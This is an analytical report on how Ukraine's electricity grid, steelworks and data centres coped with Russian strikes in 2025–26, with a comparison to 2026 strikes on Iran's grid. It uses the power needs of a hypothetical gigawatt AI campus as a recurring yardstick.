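Ukraine expected to have 17.6 GW of generating capacity for the winter of 2025–26, and Russian strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 GW. Without repairs, 8.6 GW would have remained, but the country had about 11 GW in mid-January 2026, partly because crews were returning plants to service while the attacks went on. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported on 5 March that crews had partly restored 3.5 GW since October.

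Imports from the European Union (EU) could add about 2.1 GW, and new small power plants about 0.9 GW. Together with repairs, these could have supplied at most 6.5 GW, more than a third of the 18 GW that Ukraine needed on the coldest evenings. The actual contribution was smaller because Russia struck repaired plants again and power from the western border could not always reach the east.

### Crews and spare parts

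Repair crews often had damaged transmission equipment working again within hours or days, according to *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026), a study for the think tank Green Deal Ukraina. Engineers routed power around wrecked substations and stripped damaged equipment for parts, as Iraqi engineers had in 1991, according to a 2026 essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. A bypass restores supply long before anyone replaces the wrecked equipment, but it leaves the grid with fewer alternative routes if something else fails.

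The IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, a study of what other countries can learn from Ukraine, attributes much of the speed of repairs to staffing. In peacetime, power companies increasingly hire contractors for maintenance. Ukrainian companies that had engineers on their own payroll could start work immediately, even under fire. They also trained people to do several jobs and kept parts on site, which let repairs continue when deliveries stopped.

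Repairs also cause outages. Crews can't work on live equipment, so operators have to disconnect customers until the repairs are done, the energy ministry said in October 2026, according to the Ukrainian television channel 5 Kanal.

After the worst days of February 2026, when the damage was mainly to the network, supply recovered within about a month. Strikes on high-voltage substations forced nuclear plants to reduce their output, and on 7 February Kyiv was getting one and a half to two hours of electricity a day (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026). In survey data that Stubbe and colleagues used, the average outage across the regions fell from almost 12 hours on 8 February to less than two hours by the end of the month or early March. The reactors could return to full output once crews had repaired the network around them. Imports and milder weather probably helped too.

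Power stations took longer to repair. By 4 April crews had restored 4 GW, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026). Energy minister Denys Shmyhal said that more than 14,000 workers had restored 85 percent of thermal generation and 66 percent of hydroelectric generation.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with 4 GW out of 9, which is 44 percent. They fit if combined heat and power plants, which the ministry lists separately from other thermal plants, accounted for 3 to 4 GW of the damage and crews had restored almost none of that. Otherwise the minister must have been measuring something else, such as progress on the repairs companies had planned.

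From October to early March, Russia damaged about 1.7 GW of capacity a month and crews restored about 0.7 GW a month. Even without new attacks, crews working at that pace would have needed another eight months, until November, to restore the remaining 5.5 GW, and they had probably done the easiest repairs first. In the spring, OSW reported that the government planned to repair or rebuild 4 GW before the next winter and to add 1.5 GW of small plants. Russia's next series of strikes began in September.

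### Replacing transformers

Large high-voltage transformers take years to make, so crews could restore power within days only where a spare was already in the country, where they could adapt a transformer from another site, or where the grid could run for a while without the lost one. A large transformer weighs more than 200 tonnes and costs millions of dollars. The Modern War Institute notes that no global stockpile exists and that delivery takes more than 24 months.

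Ukraine therefore depended heavily on its stock of spares. Foreign partners sent equipment to warehouses, which the government calls hubs, and the hubs passed it on to power companies. On 5 March Ukraine's Ministry of Energy counted 114 incoming shipments weighing 1,713 tonnes and 405 outgoing ones weighing 3,336 tonnes, apparently over the winter. The donations weighed as much as eight or nine of the largest transformers, so most of them must have been smaller items. The hubs sent out nearly twice as much as they received, which suggests they were running down earlier stocks.

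Many spare transformers that European countries could donate do not fit Ukraine's grid, because its main lines run mostly at 330,000 and 750,000 volts, while most of western Europe uses 220,000 and 400,000. The IEA advises countries to standardise their equipment before a crisis, since compatible parts make repairs much faster. It also advises them to sign agreements that give them priority with manufacturers in an emergency.

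Stubbe and colleagues call spare parts for high-voltage transformers and switchgear one of the main bottlenecks in the response to the attacks. They want Ukraine to expand its own production, possibly with Western companies as partners. Ukraine has an experienced manufacturer, but the company would need money, protection from air attack, and skilled workers exempt from conscription.

### Restoration times by type of damage

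| Damage | Time to restore |
|---|---|
| Most drone damage | Several to a dozen hours |
| Lines and substations, where crews have spares or a way round | Hours or days |
| Specialised equipment that crews must order new | Up to a year for some items, more than two for large transformers |
| Thermal plant destroyed in April 2024 | Rebuilt within 17 months |
| Destroyed turbine hall | Years |

The first row comes from OSW, the second from Stubbe and colleagues, the fourth from the IEA and the last from the Modern War Institute. The third row combines the institute's figure for transformers with the Kyiv Independent's report that some equipment takes up to a year to produce.

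The last two rows partly conflict. The plant in the fourth row is Trypilska, the main power supplier to the Kyiv region until Russia destroyed it. The IEA described it as "recently rebuilt" when Russian drones severely damaged it again in September 2025. Either the estimate of years is too pessimistic for a plant that the government makes its priority, or crews had rebuilt only part of Trypilska. The heat and power plant that Russia destroyed in Kyiv in February 2026 may never return to service. OSW found it considerably harder to predict whether Ukraine could rebuild it than whether the grid would hold through the spring.

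Ukraine's grid recovered enough to meet all demand in some seasons but not in others. In September 2026 the country had enough electricity to sell some to Moldova, Hungary and Romania, but emergency cuts returned in October, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

### Electricity from the neighbours

In March 2022, weeks after the invasion, Ukraine synchronized its grid with continental Europe's, which has since let power flow directly between them. Ukraine imported a record 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, according to the IEA, and 1.26 TWh in February 2026 alone, according to OSW, an average of 1.9 GW.

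Grid operators on both sides of the border limit these flows to keep the lines from overloading. The limit was 2.1 GW in the winter of 2024–25 and 2.45 GW by early 2026. Moldova shares this limit, and Stubbe and colleagues put Ukraine's maximum share at about 2.08 GW. February's average was 90 percent of that share. A 1 GW AI campus would have used almost half of what Ukraine could import.

For much of the winter the lines had been far from full, partly because of Ukraine's own market rules. The authorities capped the price on the day-ahead market, where traders sell electricity for the following day, so when power cost more than the cap in Hungary or Poland, traders lost money selling it to Ukraine. On 17 January Ukraine raised the cap to 15,000 hryvnias per megawatt-hour, about €300, and average imports rose from 775 MW to more than 1,700 MW. The severe shortage at the time must also have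 increased demand for imports, so the higher cap may not explain the whole rise.

The Kyiv Independent reported the minister's total for December to February as 3.6 TWh. That is about 1 TWh more than these averages imply, perhaps because the total includes purchases that the averages leave out.

Price caps were still a problem the following autumn. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security 2026*, which the news agency RBC-Ukraine (2026) summarised in November, found that the caps had at times held imports back. The IEA added that imports could not fully cover a winter shortage even at attractive prices.

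OSW estimates that imports covered about 20 percent of Ukraine's electricity consumption over the winter. Power cuts had reduced consumption, so imports met a smaller share of demand. Imports of 2.08 GW would have covered about 12 percent of the 18 GW peak.

The supply also depended on politics. Hungary provided nearly half of the imports in February and Slovakia 18 percent. Together they were providing roughly 13 percent of the electricity Ukraine consumed. Both governments threatened to stop exports unless Russian oil flowed again through a pipeline across Ukraine. Russian shelling of a pumping station had halted the oil in January. Neither country carried out the threat, although Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency deliveries. Ukraine's grid operator expected little effect because such deliveries had been rare and small.

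New lines to Romania, Poland and Slovakia should raise the import limit by 1.5 GW over two years. Stubbe and colleagues also suggest a quicker improvement, using sensors to measure the actual weather conditions around existing lines. These lines could then carry 15 to 30 percent more power, because operators normally assume that the weather does little to cool them.

### Walls, nets and shelters

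The IEA describes three levels of protection that Ukraine developed with NATO's help and uses at its energy sites. The first uses sandbags, nets, concrete barriers and gabions (wire cages filled with stones) to shield equipment from debris and near misses. The second surrounds key equipment with reinforced concrete and adds electronic defences against drones. In tests, both reduced the damage from indirect hits by about half.

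Only the third level of protection, putting equipment underground or inside heavy shelters, can survive a direct missile strike. Ukraine has built little of it because adding it to existing sites is slow, difficult and expensive. Tokyo, Zurich and Shanghai have underground substations that run at up to about 500,000 volts, but nobody has yet put a complete 750,000-volt substation underground. Stubbe and colleagues roughly estimate that an underground substation costs three times as much as an ordinary one, and they recommend burying only the most important parts at selected sites.

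It is hard to tell how much the protection has achieved. In 2024 the government said that it had reinforced 85 percent of Ukraine's energy facilities, according to the Kyiv Independent's *This winter will be the sternest test yet*. Strikes the following year still damaged 9 GW of generation. The reinforcement could have been useful despite this damage, because the 85 percent may refer mostly to the first level, and a power station's boilers and turbines are much harder to enclose than a transformer. Stubbe and colleagues credit priority air defence and the protection of large transformers and switchgear with reducing the risk of a nationwide blackout. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who ran the grid operator Ukrenergo from 2020 to 2024, told 5 Kanal in October 2026 that the protection of energy sites was the only part of the winter preparations that was substantially better than in earlier years.

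The shelters were still unfinished in December 2026, when Shmyhal ordered companies to speed up work at priority sites in and around Kyiv, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026). In late November President Zelenskyy approved a ban on media coverage of strike damage, repairs and the building of protective structures, according to ABC News' *Russian air attacks hit Ukrainian energy sites in 6 regions* (2026). The ban will make it even harder for outsiders to judge the results.

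### Small plants and batteries

An attacker gains less from hitting a small plant than a large one, so the IEA has urged Ukraine to spread its generation over many sites. The ministry reported in March 2026 that about 900 MW of small-scale generation had come into service, including 400 MW of new gas-fired plants and cogeneration units, which produce heat as well as electricity. Ukrainians have also installed an estimated 1.5 GW of rooftop solar panels since the invasion. Solar panels help least when the shortage is worst, and Stubbe and colleagues calculate that another 1 GW could in theory have reduced the power cuts of January 2026 by only 10 percent.

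Batteries can store electricity at night for use during the evening peak. In 2025 DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, and the American supplier Fluence built a battery system at six sites that can deliver 200 MW for two hours. It cost €125 million, and construction took six months, though planning had begun years earlier. The system can power 600,000 homes for two hours, but it stores only as much electricity as a gigawatt campus uses in 24 minutes.

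Small plants and batteries helped most where they kept one essential service running. In a southern city, a water utility with solar panels and a battery kept its pumps going through a blackout of about 12 hours on 14 January 2026. The panels met 17 percent of the utility's needs over 11 days that month. The utility charged the battery mainly from the grid between cuts and used it to supply the rest during outages. Another city connected 12.5 MW of small generators to its heating network so that its large boiler plants could run without the grid at the winter peaks. In Kyiv, districts with many small boiler houses coped better with the loss of the big heat and power plants than districts that depended on those plants.

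The government also began paying owners' associations in apartment blocks in and around Kyiv to install batteries, inverters and other backup equipment. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that the pilot budget of 800 million hryvnias (€16 million) would buy 40 to 45 MW. The scheme received more than 1,150 applications in February alone.

Much of the equipment contributed less to the national supply than it could have. Many generators powered only their owners' buildings, and small producers hesitated to sell to the grid because of late payments. In mid-2025 other market participants owed Ukrenergo 66.5 billion hryvnias. The IEA said in its 2026 assessment that connecting generators already delivered to Ukraine was among the measures that could help most that winter.

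Replacing the old system with a dispersed one would cost far more than these projects. The IEA (2024) estimated that a system of small gas plants would cost nearly $12.8 billion to build. A mix that also included solar, wind and batteries would cost $15.5 billion to $23 billion to build, but about 6 percent less to run each year because it would need less imported fuel and electricity.

The main weakness of small generators is their need for fuel. Russian strikes have closed Ukraine's last working refinery, and the country imports almost all its petrol and diesel. Fuel imports rose to nearly 1 million tonnes a month in December 2025 and January 2026. OSW believes this was mainly because people were running generators during the power cuts. The war in Iran then raised the price of diesel at Ukrainian filling stations by 35 percent between the beginning of March and 25 March.

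### Repair against renewed attack

An attacker can strike a power station again once it has been repaired, and can choose when to do so. OSW warned in the spring of 2026 that Russia might hold back over the summer and then hit repaired plants in the autumn, too late for Ukraine to restore them before winter. The return of the strikes in September fits that warning, although Russia had never stopped attacking altogether. Stubbe and colleagues describe Ukraine's conventional power stations as caught in a cycle of destruction and repair.

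*Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reported on 12 November that repeat strikes were now damaging equipment before crews had finished repairing it. Officials counted 79 attacks on energy, oil and gas sites in the last full week of November, and more than 40 on energy sites in the first three days of December.

Crews reconnected almost 15 million customers in November, according to h.ua. The total probably counts many households several times, because the same regions lost power repeatedly. It indicates the crews' workload better than it indicates how many people had reliable electricity.

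Russia also slowed repairs by attacking the workers. Some strikes were followed soon after by a second, when rescuers and repair crews might be at the site. The IEA found that physical barriers give little protection against this, and companies had to weigh quick repairs against the lives of their staff. Stubbe and colleagues reported in March 2026 that more than 300 energy workers had died since 2022. According to h.ua, air-raid alerts were also interrupting work in December, when a strike on Kyiv killed three energy workers.

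The daily power cuts cause further damage. Each time power returns to a district, its heaters and refrigerators start at once, and the surge of current wears out cables and transformers that drones have not hit. Repair crews who are already busy then have more faults to fix.

### What other countries might lack

A country at war with a stronger neighbour could copy Ukraine's repair crews and stockpiles, but some of Ukraine's other advantages would be harder to reproduce. One was its grid, which had a large surplus of power stations and a dense network before the invasion. The surplus made up for much of the early damage, and the network let engineers route power around damaged sections.

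Foreign donors paid for much of the rest. More than 40 countries sent equipment in the winter of 2025–26, and by March the Ukraine Energy Support Fund, which collects donations for repairs, had raised €691 million. That is a small part of the cost, which the Modern War Institute puts at more than $16 billion for direct damage and $50.5 billion for full restoration. Ukraine also expected foreign partners to cover the €5 billion cost of regional plans to keep heat, water and power running under attack.

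The three nuclear plants provided up to 7.7 GW, about 70 percent of the roughly 11 GW that Ukraine had in mid-January 2026. Russia has spared the reactors, presumably because a nuclear accident would harm Russia too. A country that depended on gas and coal plants would have no large source of power that an attacker was reluctant to destroy.

Ukraine also borders EU countries that Russia has not bombed, whose power stations and factories worked normally throughout. The Modern War Institute contrasts Ukraine with Taiwan. Taiwan's grid is much more isolated, so in an invasion it could not expect to import electricity or emergency equipment as Ukraine did. Serbia, like Ukraine, had neighbours that could sell it power, while Iraq in 1991 had to manage with salvaged parts.

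## Ukrainian steelworks, mines and data centres during the power cuts

Repairs, imports and small power plants did not make up the electricity shortfall on Ukraine's coldest evenings, so the authorities cut supplies to large industrial users first. These firms are the closest wartime parallel to an AI campus, but the match is not exact, because a steelworks with blast furnaces gets most of its energy from coal and uses electricity mainly for fans, pumps, rolling mills and mines, whereas a campus runs on electricity alone.

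### Industry gives up power first

When supply runs short, Ukrainian operators first impose capacity limits, which reduce a firm's consumption without disconnecting it. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy applies these limits to all industrial users and to other customers with connections of 300 kilowatts (kW) or more. In November 2024, schedules in several regions listed the major consumers and the level to which each had to cut its use (Tunik-Fryz, 2024, *Ukraine reintroduces scheduled power outages, currently limited to businesses only*). A firm that ignores its limit risks losing its supply, according to the Ukrainian database Energy Map.

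If the limits don't save enough, operators start hourly outages for households and other businesses, which they divide into six groups. Under martial law, one outage may last up to six hours, with an hour's leeway, and at least two hours of supply must follow. The worst permitted cycle would leave a customer without power for almost 19 hours a day, so the 20-hour outages of January 2026 exceeded what the rules allow.

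Regional authorities list the critical users that are exempt from hourly outages, but Komersant Ukrainian's *Regional State Administrations are to approve lists of critical facilities* (2026) explains that these users have priority only up to their "minimum necessary load". In December 2025 the government ordered a review of the lists to free electricity for households, and in August 2026 it required separate lists for winter and summer, partly for the same reason. If an AI campus were on such a list, officials would have to decide whether its minimum necessary load included the chips or only the equipment that keeps the site safe.

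Industry was also among the last to get its full supply back. By mid-March 2026 households had some days without cuts, but on 17 March Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) still limited businesses' power use in every region from 17:00 to 22:00. A campus that had to halve its consumption for those five hours would have lost about a tenth of its daily computing. h.ua reported that on 3 December 2026 most regions again had hourly outages and limits on industry.

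### Buying an exemption

A firm can avoid most scheduled restrictions by bringing its own electricity. The government has changed the required share repeatedly.

| Period | Condition for exemption |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Cut consumption by at least 50% at peak hours and 25% at mid-peak hours |
| May to September 2023 | Import 30% of consumption |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Import 50% |
| From June 2024 | Import 80% |
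| From late November 2024 | Import or generate 60%, counted hour by hour |
| From August 2026 | Obtain 80% from imports, the firm's own plant or small gas plants nearby |

*Managing load shedding in Ukraine* (Carr, Mikhnych and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2022 condition, and Bukvy's *Ukraine's goverment to ease power outage rules for businesses* gives the next three. Komersant Ukrainian reports the 60 percent rule in *The Cabinet of Ministers has changed the rule* (2024) and the current 80 percent rule in *A Reliable Power Supply Instead of Blackout Schedules*. The government presented the current rule as a relaxation because firms can now count electricity from gas plants on the same local network, although 80 percent is higher than the 60 percent it set in 2024.

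Under the import rules that Carr and colleagues describe, a firm needed its distributor's approval, an automatic meter and a contract with a trader, who booked capacity on the border lines in steps of 1 MW. The firm had to announce its import schedule three days ahead. It could still lose power during emergency cuts or when its local line was down.

Carr and colleagues estimated in 2025 that imported electricity cost businesses 10 to 50 percent more than the domestic price, and diesel generation 100 to 200 percent more. Many firms paid these higher prices, which shows how much an hour without power cost them. On 3 December 2026 the energy minister asked officials to find ways for businesses to import more electricity, according to h.ua.

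A gigawatt campus would need 800 MW of its own or imported power to qualify for the exemption. That is about a third of the import limit Ukraine shares with Moldova, and nearly as much as all the small-scale generation Ukraine had brought into service by March 2026. The exemption suits factories that need a few megawatts, but a campus would take a large part of the supply other firms need to qualify.

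### ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih

Ukraine's largest steelmaker, ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih, mines its own iron ore and was built to make more than 6 million tonnes of steel a year. It belongs to the Luxembourg company ArcelorMittal.

The strikes that brought down the national grid on 23 November 2022 also disrupted the steelworks. S&P Global (2022) reported the next day that the company had suspended most production and that two open pits and an underground mine had lost power while 106 miners were below ground. Management planned to restart as soon as power returned, but as the blackout eased, grid operators rationed electricity and supplied households before factories. In 1952, by contrast, North Korea reconnected industry before the waterworks.

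Three months later the plant was running at sharply reduced levels. Its managers hoped to reach 50 percent of capacity during 2023 if the power supply held, according to S&P Global (2023). The company also blamed missile attacks and the loss of its usual transport routes. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam disrupted steelmaking again in June 2023 because its reservoir supplied 70 percent of the city's water, according to Fastmarkets' *Russia's blowing up of hydroelectric power plant in Nova Kakhovka*.

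ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih produced more in 2025 than in 2024, even though Russia's attacks on the grid intensified that autumn. Its press release, *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih produced 1.69 million tons of steel in 2025*, reports that steel output rose 2.3 percent to 1.69 million tonnes and pig iron output rose 16.9 percent to 2.53 million tonnes. The plant still made less than a third of the steel it has capacity for. Power shortages can't explain most of that gap, because Ukraine had enough electricity from June to September 2025 to be a net exporter. But they did keep the company from running two blast furnaces continuously, as it had planned, and limited output at its mines, according to SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih reports higher output for 2025 despite wartime constraints*.

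The power shortage had its clearest effect in the winter of 2025–26. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the company said it made less pig iron in January 2026 than in November 2025 because it lacked electricity. The company also announced that it would close its foundry and machine works, which supports the main plant, and gave the high price of electricity as the main reason. Attacks on the grid had forced it to buy imported power at even higher prices. It kept its core production going but gave up a supporting business permanently, even though the shortage was temporary.

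By March the company again planned to run two blast furnaces throughout 2026, and its mines were working at about 75 percent of capacity, or 7.5 million tonnes of concentrate a year (SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih struggles with energy costs and CBAM impact* (2026)). The same article gives a pre-war capacity of about 1 million tonnes a month, which would make 7.5 million tonnes about 62 percent of pre-war capacity. In May the company stopped several units again, this time because the railway had not delivered enough raw materials, according to SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih partially shuts down production* (2026).

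### An iron ore producer and the limits of one explanation

Ferrexpo, which makes iron ore pellets for European steelmakers, cut output by 47 percent, from 6.07 million tonnes in 2024 to 3.2 million in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026) attributes the fall to strikes that left Ferrexpo's plants in the Poltava region short of power.

Russia's concentrated attacks on electricity, which began in October 2025, cannot fully explain why Ferrexpo's output fell to 3.2 million tonnes that year. At its 2024 rate, the company would have made about 4.5 million tonnes in the first nine months, so production must have been well below normal before the autumn. Local outages may account for some of that. Ferrexpo's export routes through the Black Sea were also closed, and it could send pellets to customers only by rail. Its acting chief executive, Lucio Genovese, called the fourth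 quarter "one of the most challenging" since the invasion, which fits a power shortage that made an already bad year worse.

### When missiles hit the furnaces

Direct strikes rather than power cuts nearly stopped Ukraine's steel industry in 2026. Missiles hit the Kryvyi Rih works four times, killing six workers and halting iron and steel production, according to h.ua's *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih переводить підприємство у режим «холодної зупинки» після ударів РФ* (2026). On 25 September ArcelorMittal (2026) said it could not safely restart the plant. In October the company began a cold shutdown, a controlled closure that preserves the equipment and takes about two months.

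Коммерсантъ's *FT сообщила об остановке четырех основных сталезаводов Украины* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that strikes damaged both working blast furnaces at ArcelorMittal's site. About 1,500 people will look after the site, and another 11,000 will stay at home on two-thirds of their pay. The company will consider reopening only after the fighting ends.

Metinvest, the other big steel group, suffered similar damage. Its two main plants, Zaporizhstal and Kametstal, came under attack from 27 ballistic missiles in three months, according to DSnews.ua's *Російські удари переводять українську економіку в кризовий режим* (2026), which draws on the business news service IntelliNews. After strikes on the blast furnaces of three large companies in early September, about 90 percent of Ukraine's steelmaking capacity stood idle, and monthly output was 131,000 tonnes, 78.5 percent less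 than a year earlier. Metinvest told the magazine Focus that Ukraine made no steel for a week in September, for the first time in 100 years (Бережна, 2026, *Україна вперше за 100 років не виплавила жодної тонни сталі за тиждень*).

Economic problems also keep the works closed. The Financial Times gave unprofitability as one reason the four main steelworks had stopped, and expensive electricity adds to the industry's costs. But in four years of power cuts, the Kryvyi Rih plant had always resumed production. Missile strikes on the plant closed it within weeks, probably until the end of the war.

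### The wider economy

Industrial output fell by 2.4 percent in 2025, and the economy grew by 1.8 percent, less than most forecasters had expected. The Centre for Economic Strategy, a Ukrainian think tank, attributed the shortfall to attacks on the energy system, according to Euromaidan Press. Livestock farming shrank because blackouts shut off ventilation and refrigeration. By the third quarter of 2026 the economy was shrinking, but Russia was also striking steelworks, railways and ports, so the decline can't be used to measure the effect of the power cuts.

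Ukrainian arms production grew throughout the power cuts. The Institute for the Study of War put it at $50 billion, 50 times the 2022 level, though that figure probably reflects capacity rather than sales. Ukraine planned to buy 7 million drones in 2026. Drone workshops are scattered and small enough to run on a generator, which makes them more like North Vietnam's dispersed factories than like a steelworks.

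### Phone networks, data centres and diesel

The government exempted mobile phone operators from scheduled cuts but ordered them to prepare for outages. Ukrinform's *Ukraine exempts mobile network operators from forced blackouts* reports that they had until 1 February 2025 to be able to run their networks for up to ten hours without outside power. The operators called ten hours of full autonomy an extreme challenge. Each mast needs only a few kilowatts, but thousands of sites need batteries and generators, and someone has to refuel the generators.

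Backup power is simpler for a commercial data centre because its load is in one place. A data centre with a connection of 300 kW or more comes under the same capacity limits as a factory unless it is on the critical list or qualifies for the 80 percent exemption. A site that draws 1 MW and loses grid power for ten hours a day would need about 2,500 litres of diesel a day, since a generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. At the €1.33 a litre that Carr and colleagues assume, the fuel would cost about €3,300 a day, compared with €1,200 for the same electricity from the grid. One road tanker could supply the site for more than a week.

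Carr and colleagues put fuel consumption much lower, at 10 litres per 100 kilowatt-hours. That cannot be right, because a litre of diesel contains only about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy and generators lose more than half of it. Their estimate that diesel power costs two to three times the domestic price fits the higher figure.

Some digital services can also move to servers in another country. A bank's records take up little computing capacity, so many foreign data centres could host them. A large training run can move only if its owner has a comparable number of chips free elsewhere.

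Heavy industry could not switch to generators in the same way. ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih has its own heat and power plants and looked into building more. Its government relations director told Interfax-Ukraine that the potential for this was limited and the cost very high for a company that needed so much power.

A gigawatt campus on diesel would burn 6 million litres a day, at a cost of about €8 million. Over February 2026 it would have burned some 140,000 tonnes, almost a fifth of the 756,000 tonnes of petrol and diesel that Ukraine imported that month, by OSW's count. Ukraine was in its worst winter of power cuts, and imports were nearly 50 percent higher than in the previous February. Even if all the extra fuel had gone into generators as efficient as the ones assumed here, they would have produced an average of about 1.8 GW, which is not enough for two such campuses.

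## Iran and the Gulf states in 2026: a grid and data centres under attack

Missiles closed the Kryvyi Rih steelworks when power cuts had not, and the war that began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 allows a similar comparison for data centres. American and Israeli strikes damaged Iran's grid, and Iranian drones damaged Gulf buildings owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Most Iranians who lost power seem to have got it back within hours. In September AWS was still replacing equipment and could not say when its services would return.

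### Trump's threats against the power plants

Iran responded to the first strikes by firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, and from 2 March it partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil trade. On 21 March President Donald Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait or have its power plants destroyed, "starting with the biggest one first", according to TRT World's *Trump has threatened to obliterate Iran’s power grid* (2026). He made similar threats until late July.

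| Date | Threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Destroy the power plants unless the strait opened within 48 hours | Trump moved the deadline to 28 March, then to 6 April |
| 5 April | Strike power plants and bridges unless it opened by 7 April | A two-week ceasefire on 8 April, later extended |
| 10 June | Strike power plants and bridges because Iran was slow to agree a deal | A 60-day truce from 17 June, which collapsed in July |
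| 15 July | Knock out "all their power plants" the following week | Strikes on some power facilities in the south |
| 22 July | Destroy one bridge or power plant for every munition Iran fired at shipping | No reported campaign against the plants |

*Iran’s electric grid is one of the most decentralised in the world* (Aris, 2026) reports the shifting deadlines, and The New Arab's *Iran says its electricity system will be able to handle potential US* (2026) reports the April threat. The later threats appear in The Jerusalem Post's *US may strike Iranian bridges, power plants over failing talks*, Naharnet's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026) and Washington Examiner's *Trump threatened Iran’s key infrastructure*.

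Trump carried out only a small part of what he threatened. When American bombing resumed in July, its targets widened from coastal radars and launch sites to at least six bridges and tunnels around the port city of Bandar Abbas, according to The Washington Post's *Trump’s infrastructure strikes leave Iran’s economy battered*. The strikes also destroyed power lines there, Defence24 reported. On 17 July Iran's energy ministry acknowledged "attacks on power infrastructure" for the first time in the renewed campaign, without specifying the targets (The New Indian Express, *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity*, 2026). A projectile exploded near the power plant on Kish Island, in the Gulf, and affected some generating units but did not interrupt supply, according to bne IntelliNews' *US strikes damage part of power plant on Iran's Kish Island*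 (2026).

The truce agreement formally expired on 17 August, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). A week later PBS News' *Iran’s president says U.S. memorandum is best path out of stalled war* (2026) described the war as stalled. By December 2026 the United States still seems not to have begun a general campaign against the power stations.

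Trump attributed the restraint in March to "productive" talks, which Iran denied holding. An unnamed source told Iran's Fars news agency that Trump had backed down because the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, had threatened equal retaliation, according to DW's *Iran's energy sites still on Trump's target list* (2026). An Iranian source would want to say this, but the threat was credible. The Gulf states get most of their electricity from a few very large plants, many of which also desalinate seawater. Desalination provides 42 percent of the drinking water in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 90 percent in Kuwait, according to Plowright and Alonso (2026), in *The consequences of bombing Iran's power stations*. Iran struck a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant on 18 July, which the Institute for the Study of War (2026) thought was probably a response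 to an alleged American strike on a desalination plant in southern Iran. The United States therefore had to consider its allies' grids, which were more fragile than Iran's.

### What the strikes did to Iran's grid

Most of the published figures come from Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, Iran's deputy energy minister and head of the state grid company Tavanir. On 22 April he said that American and Israeli strikes had hit more than 2,000 points in the electricity system and killed 12 of its workers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over 2,000 Iranian power grid sites hit in US-Israeli attacks* (2026). He said power returned in less than an hour in most cases, which he credited to a workforce of about 150,000, with 30,000 on duty around the clock.

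Many of these hits were probably accidental. When the count stood at 1,050, Rajabi Mashhadi said that the network runs everywhere, so a strike tends to damage some of it wherever it lands (Iran Daily's *Ministry restores power, water services despite 1,050 strikes on grid*). The New Arab reported damage to about 89 "power stations" in the network of Tehran province's electricity distribution company. Distribution companies mostly run local wires and small substations, so "power stations" is probably a mistranslation. Crews can often fix this kind of damage quickly.

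The best-documented outage was on 29 March, when parts of Tehran and the neighbouring province of Alborz lost power after strikes on electrical facilities. Iran's state news agency said that supply was largely back within an hour (Sykes and Tarek, *Tehran briefly loses power after strikes as peace push ramps up*, 2026). Rajabi Mashhadi said that the strikes had hit several transmission substations, and expected power to return to Tehran and the nearby city of Karaj within hours (The Express Tribune, *Power outages reported in parts of Iran after attacks on energy infrastructure*, 2026). Foreign news organisations that reported the outage got their restoration times from Iranian officials and state media, so their reports don't independently confirm how long it lasted.

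Iranian officials had reason to understate damage to the grid, so that it looked sturdy while Trump was threatening the power plants, and to overstate it, so that they could accuse the attackers of harming civilians. In March the energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, said that the country's "vital water and electricity infrastructure" had suffered heavy damage (The Express Tribune (2026)). On 8 April, after civilians had formed human chains around power plants to deter attacks, he said the grid was stable and had surplus capacity, but asked people to save electricity before the summer (bne IntelliNews' *Iran's power grid stable but energy minister warns of summer pressure* (2026)).

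Rajabi Mashhadi's warning about the summer proved more informative than the claim about short outages. On 7 June Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, quoted him as saying that the war had damaged 7,000 MW of power plants. Crews had returned 2,500 MW to service, but the other 4,500 MW was severely damaged. Two weeks earlier he had said that about 4,700 MW was damaged at plants supplying petrochemical and other industrial sites (Baghishov, 2026, *Iran works to secure power supply for petrochemical plants*). If that figure is part of the 7,000 MW, about two-thirds of the damaged capacity served industry.

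The 7,000 MW is 7 percent of Iran's nameplate capacity of 98,802 MW, but about 10 percent of what the system can deliver at its summer peak. The reports of short outages and of severely damaged plants are compatible because demand was low in spring, and other plants could cover the loss once crews had repaired or bypassed the broken equipment. In summer the system had no spare capacity.

Iran's parliamentary research centre expected a peak supply of 68,420 MW against demand of more than 81,000 MW, a gap of 13,640 MW, according to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran's blackout-prone power grid* (2026). The 4,500 MW of severely damaged plants would account for only a third of that gap even if they all stayed offline. Iran had already rationed electricity in earlier summers, and Brenda Shaffer of the US Naval Postgraduate School told Plowright and Alonso that the country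 was in a "very severe energy crisis" before the war.

By July Tehran had blackouts, and manufacturers reported electricity restrictions on two days a week, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist's *Heat, war and Trump's threats push Iran toward an electricity crisis*. When journalists asked about the city's electrical problems, the city councilman Mehdi Chamran told them to look at how many power facilities the attackers had hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)), but he didn't mention the older shortage.

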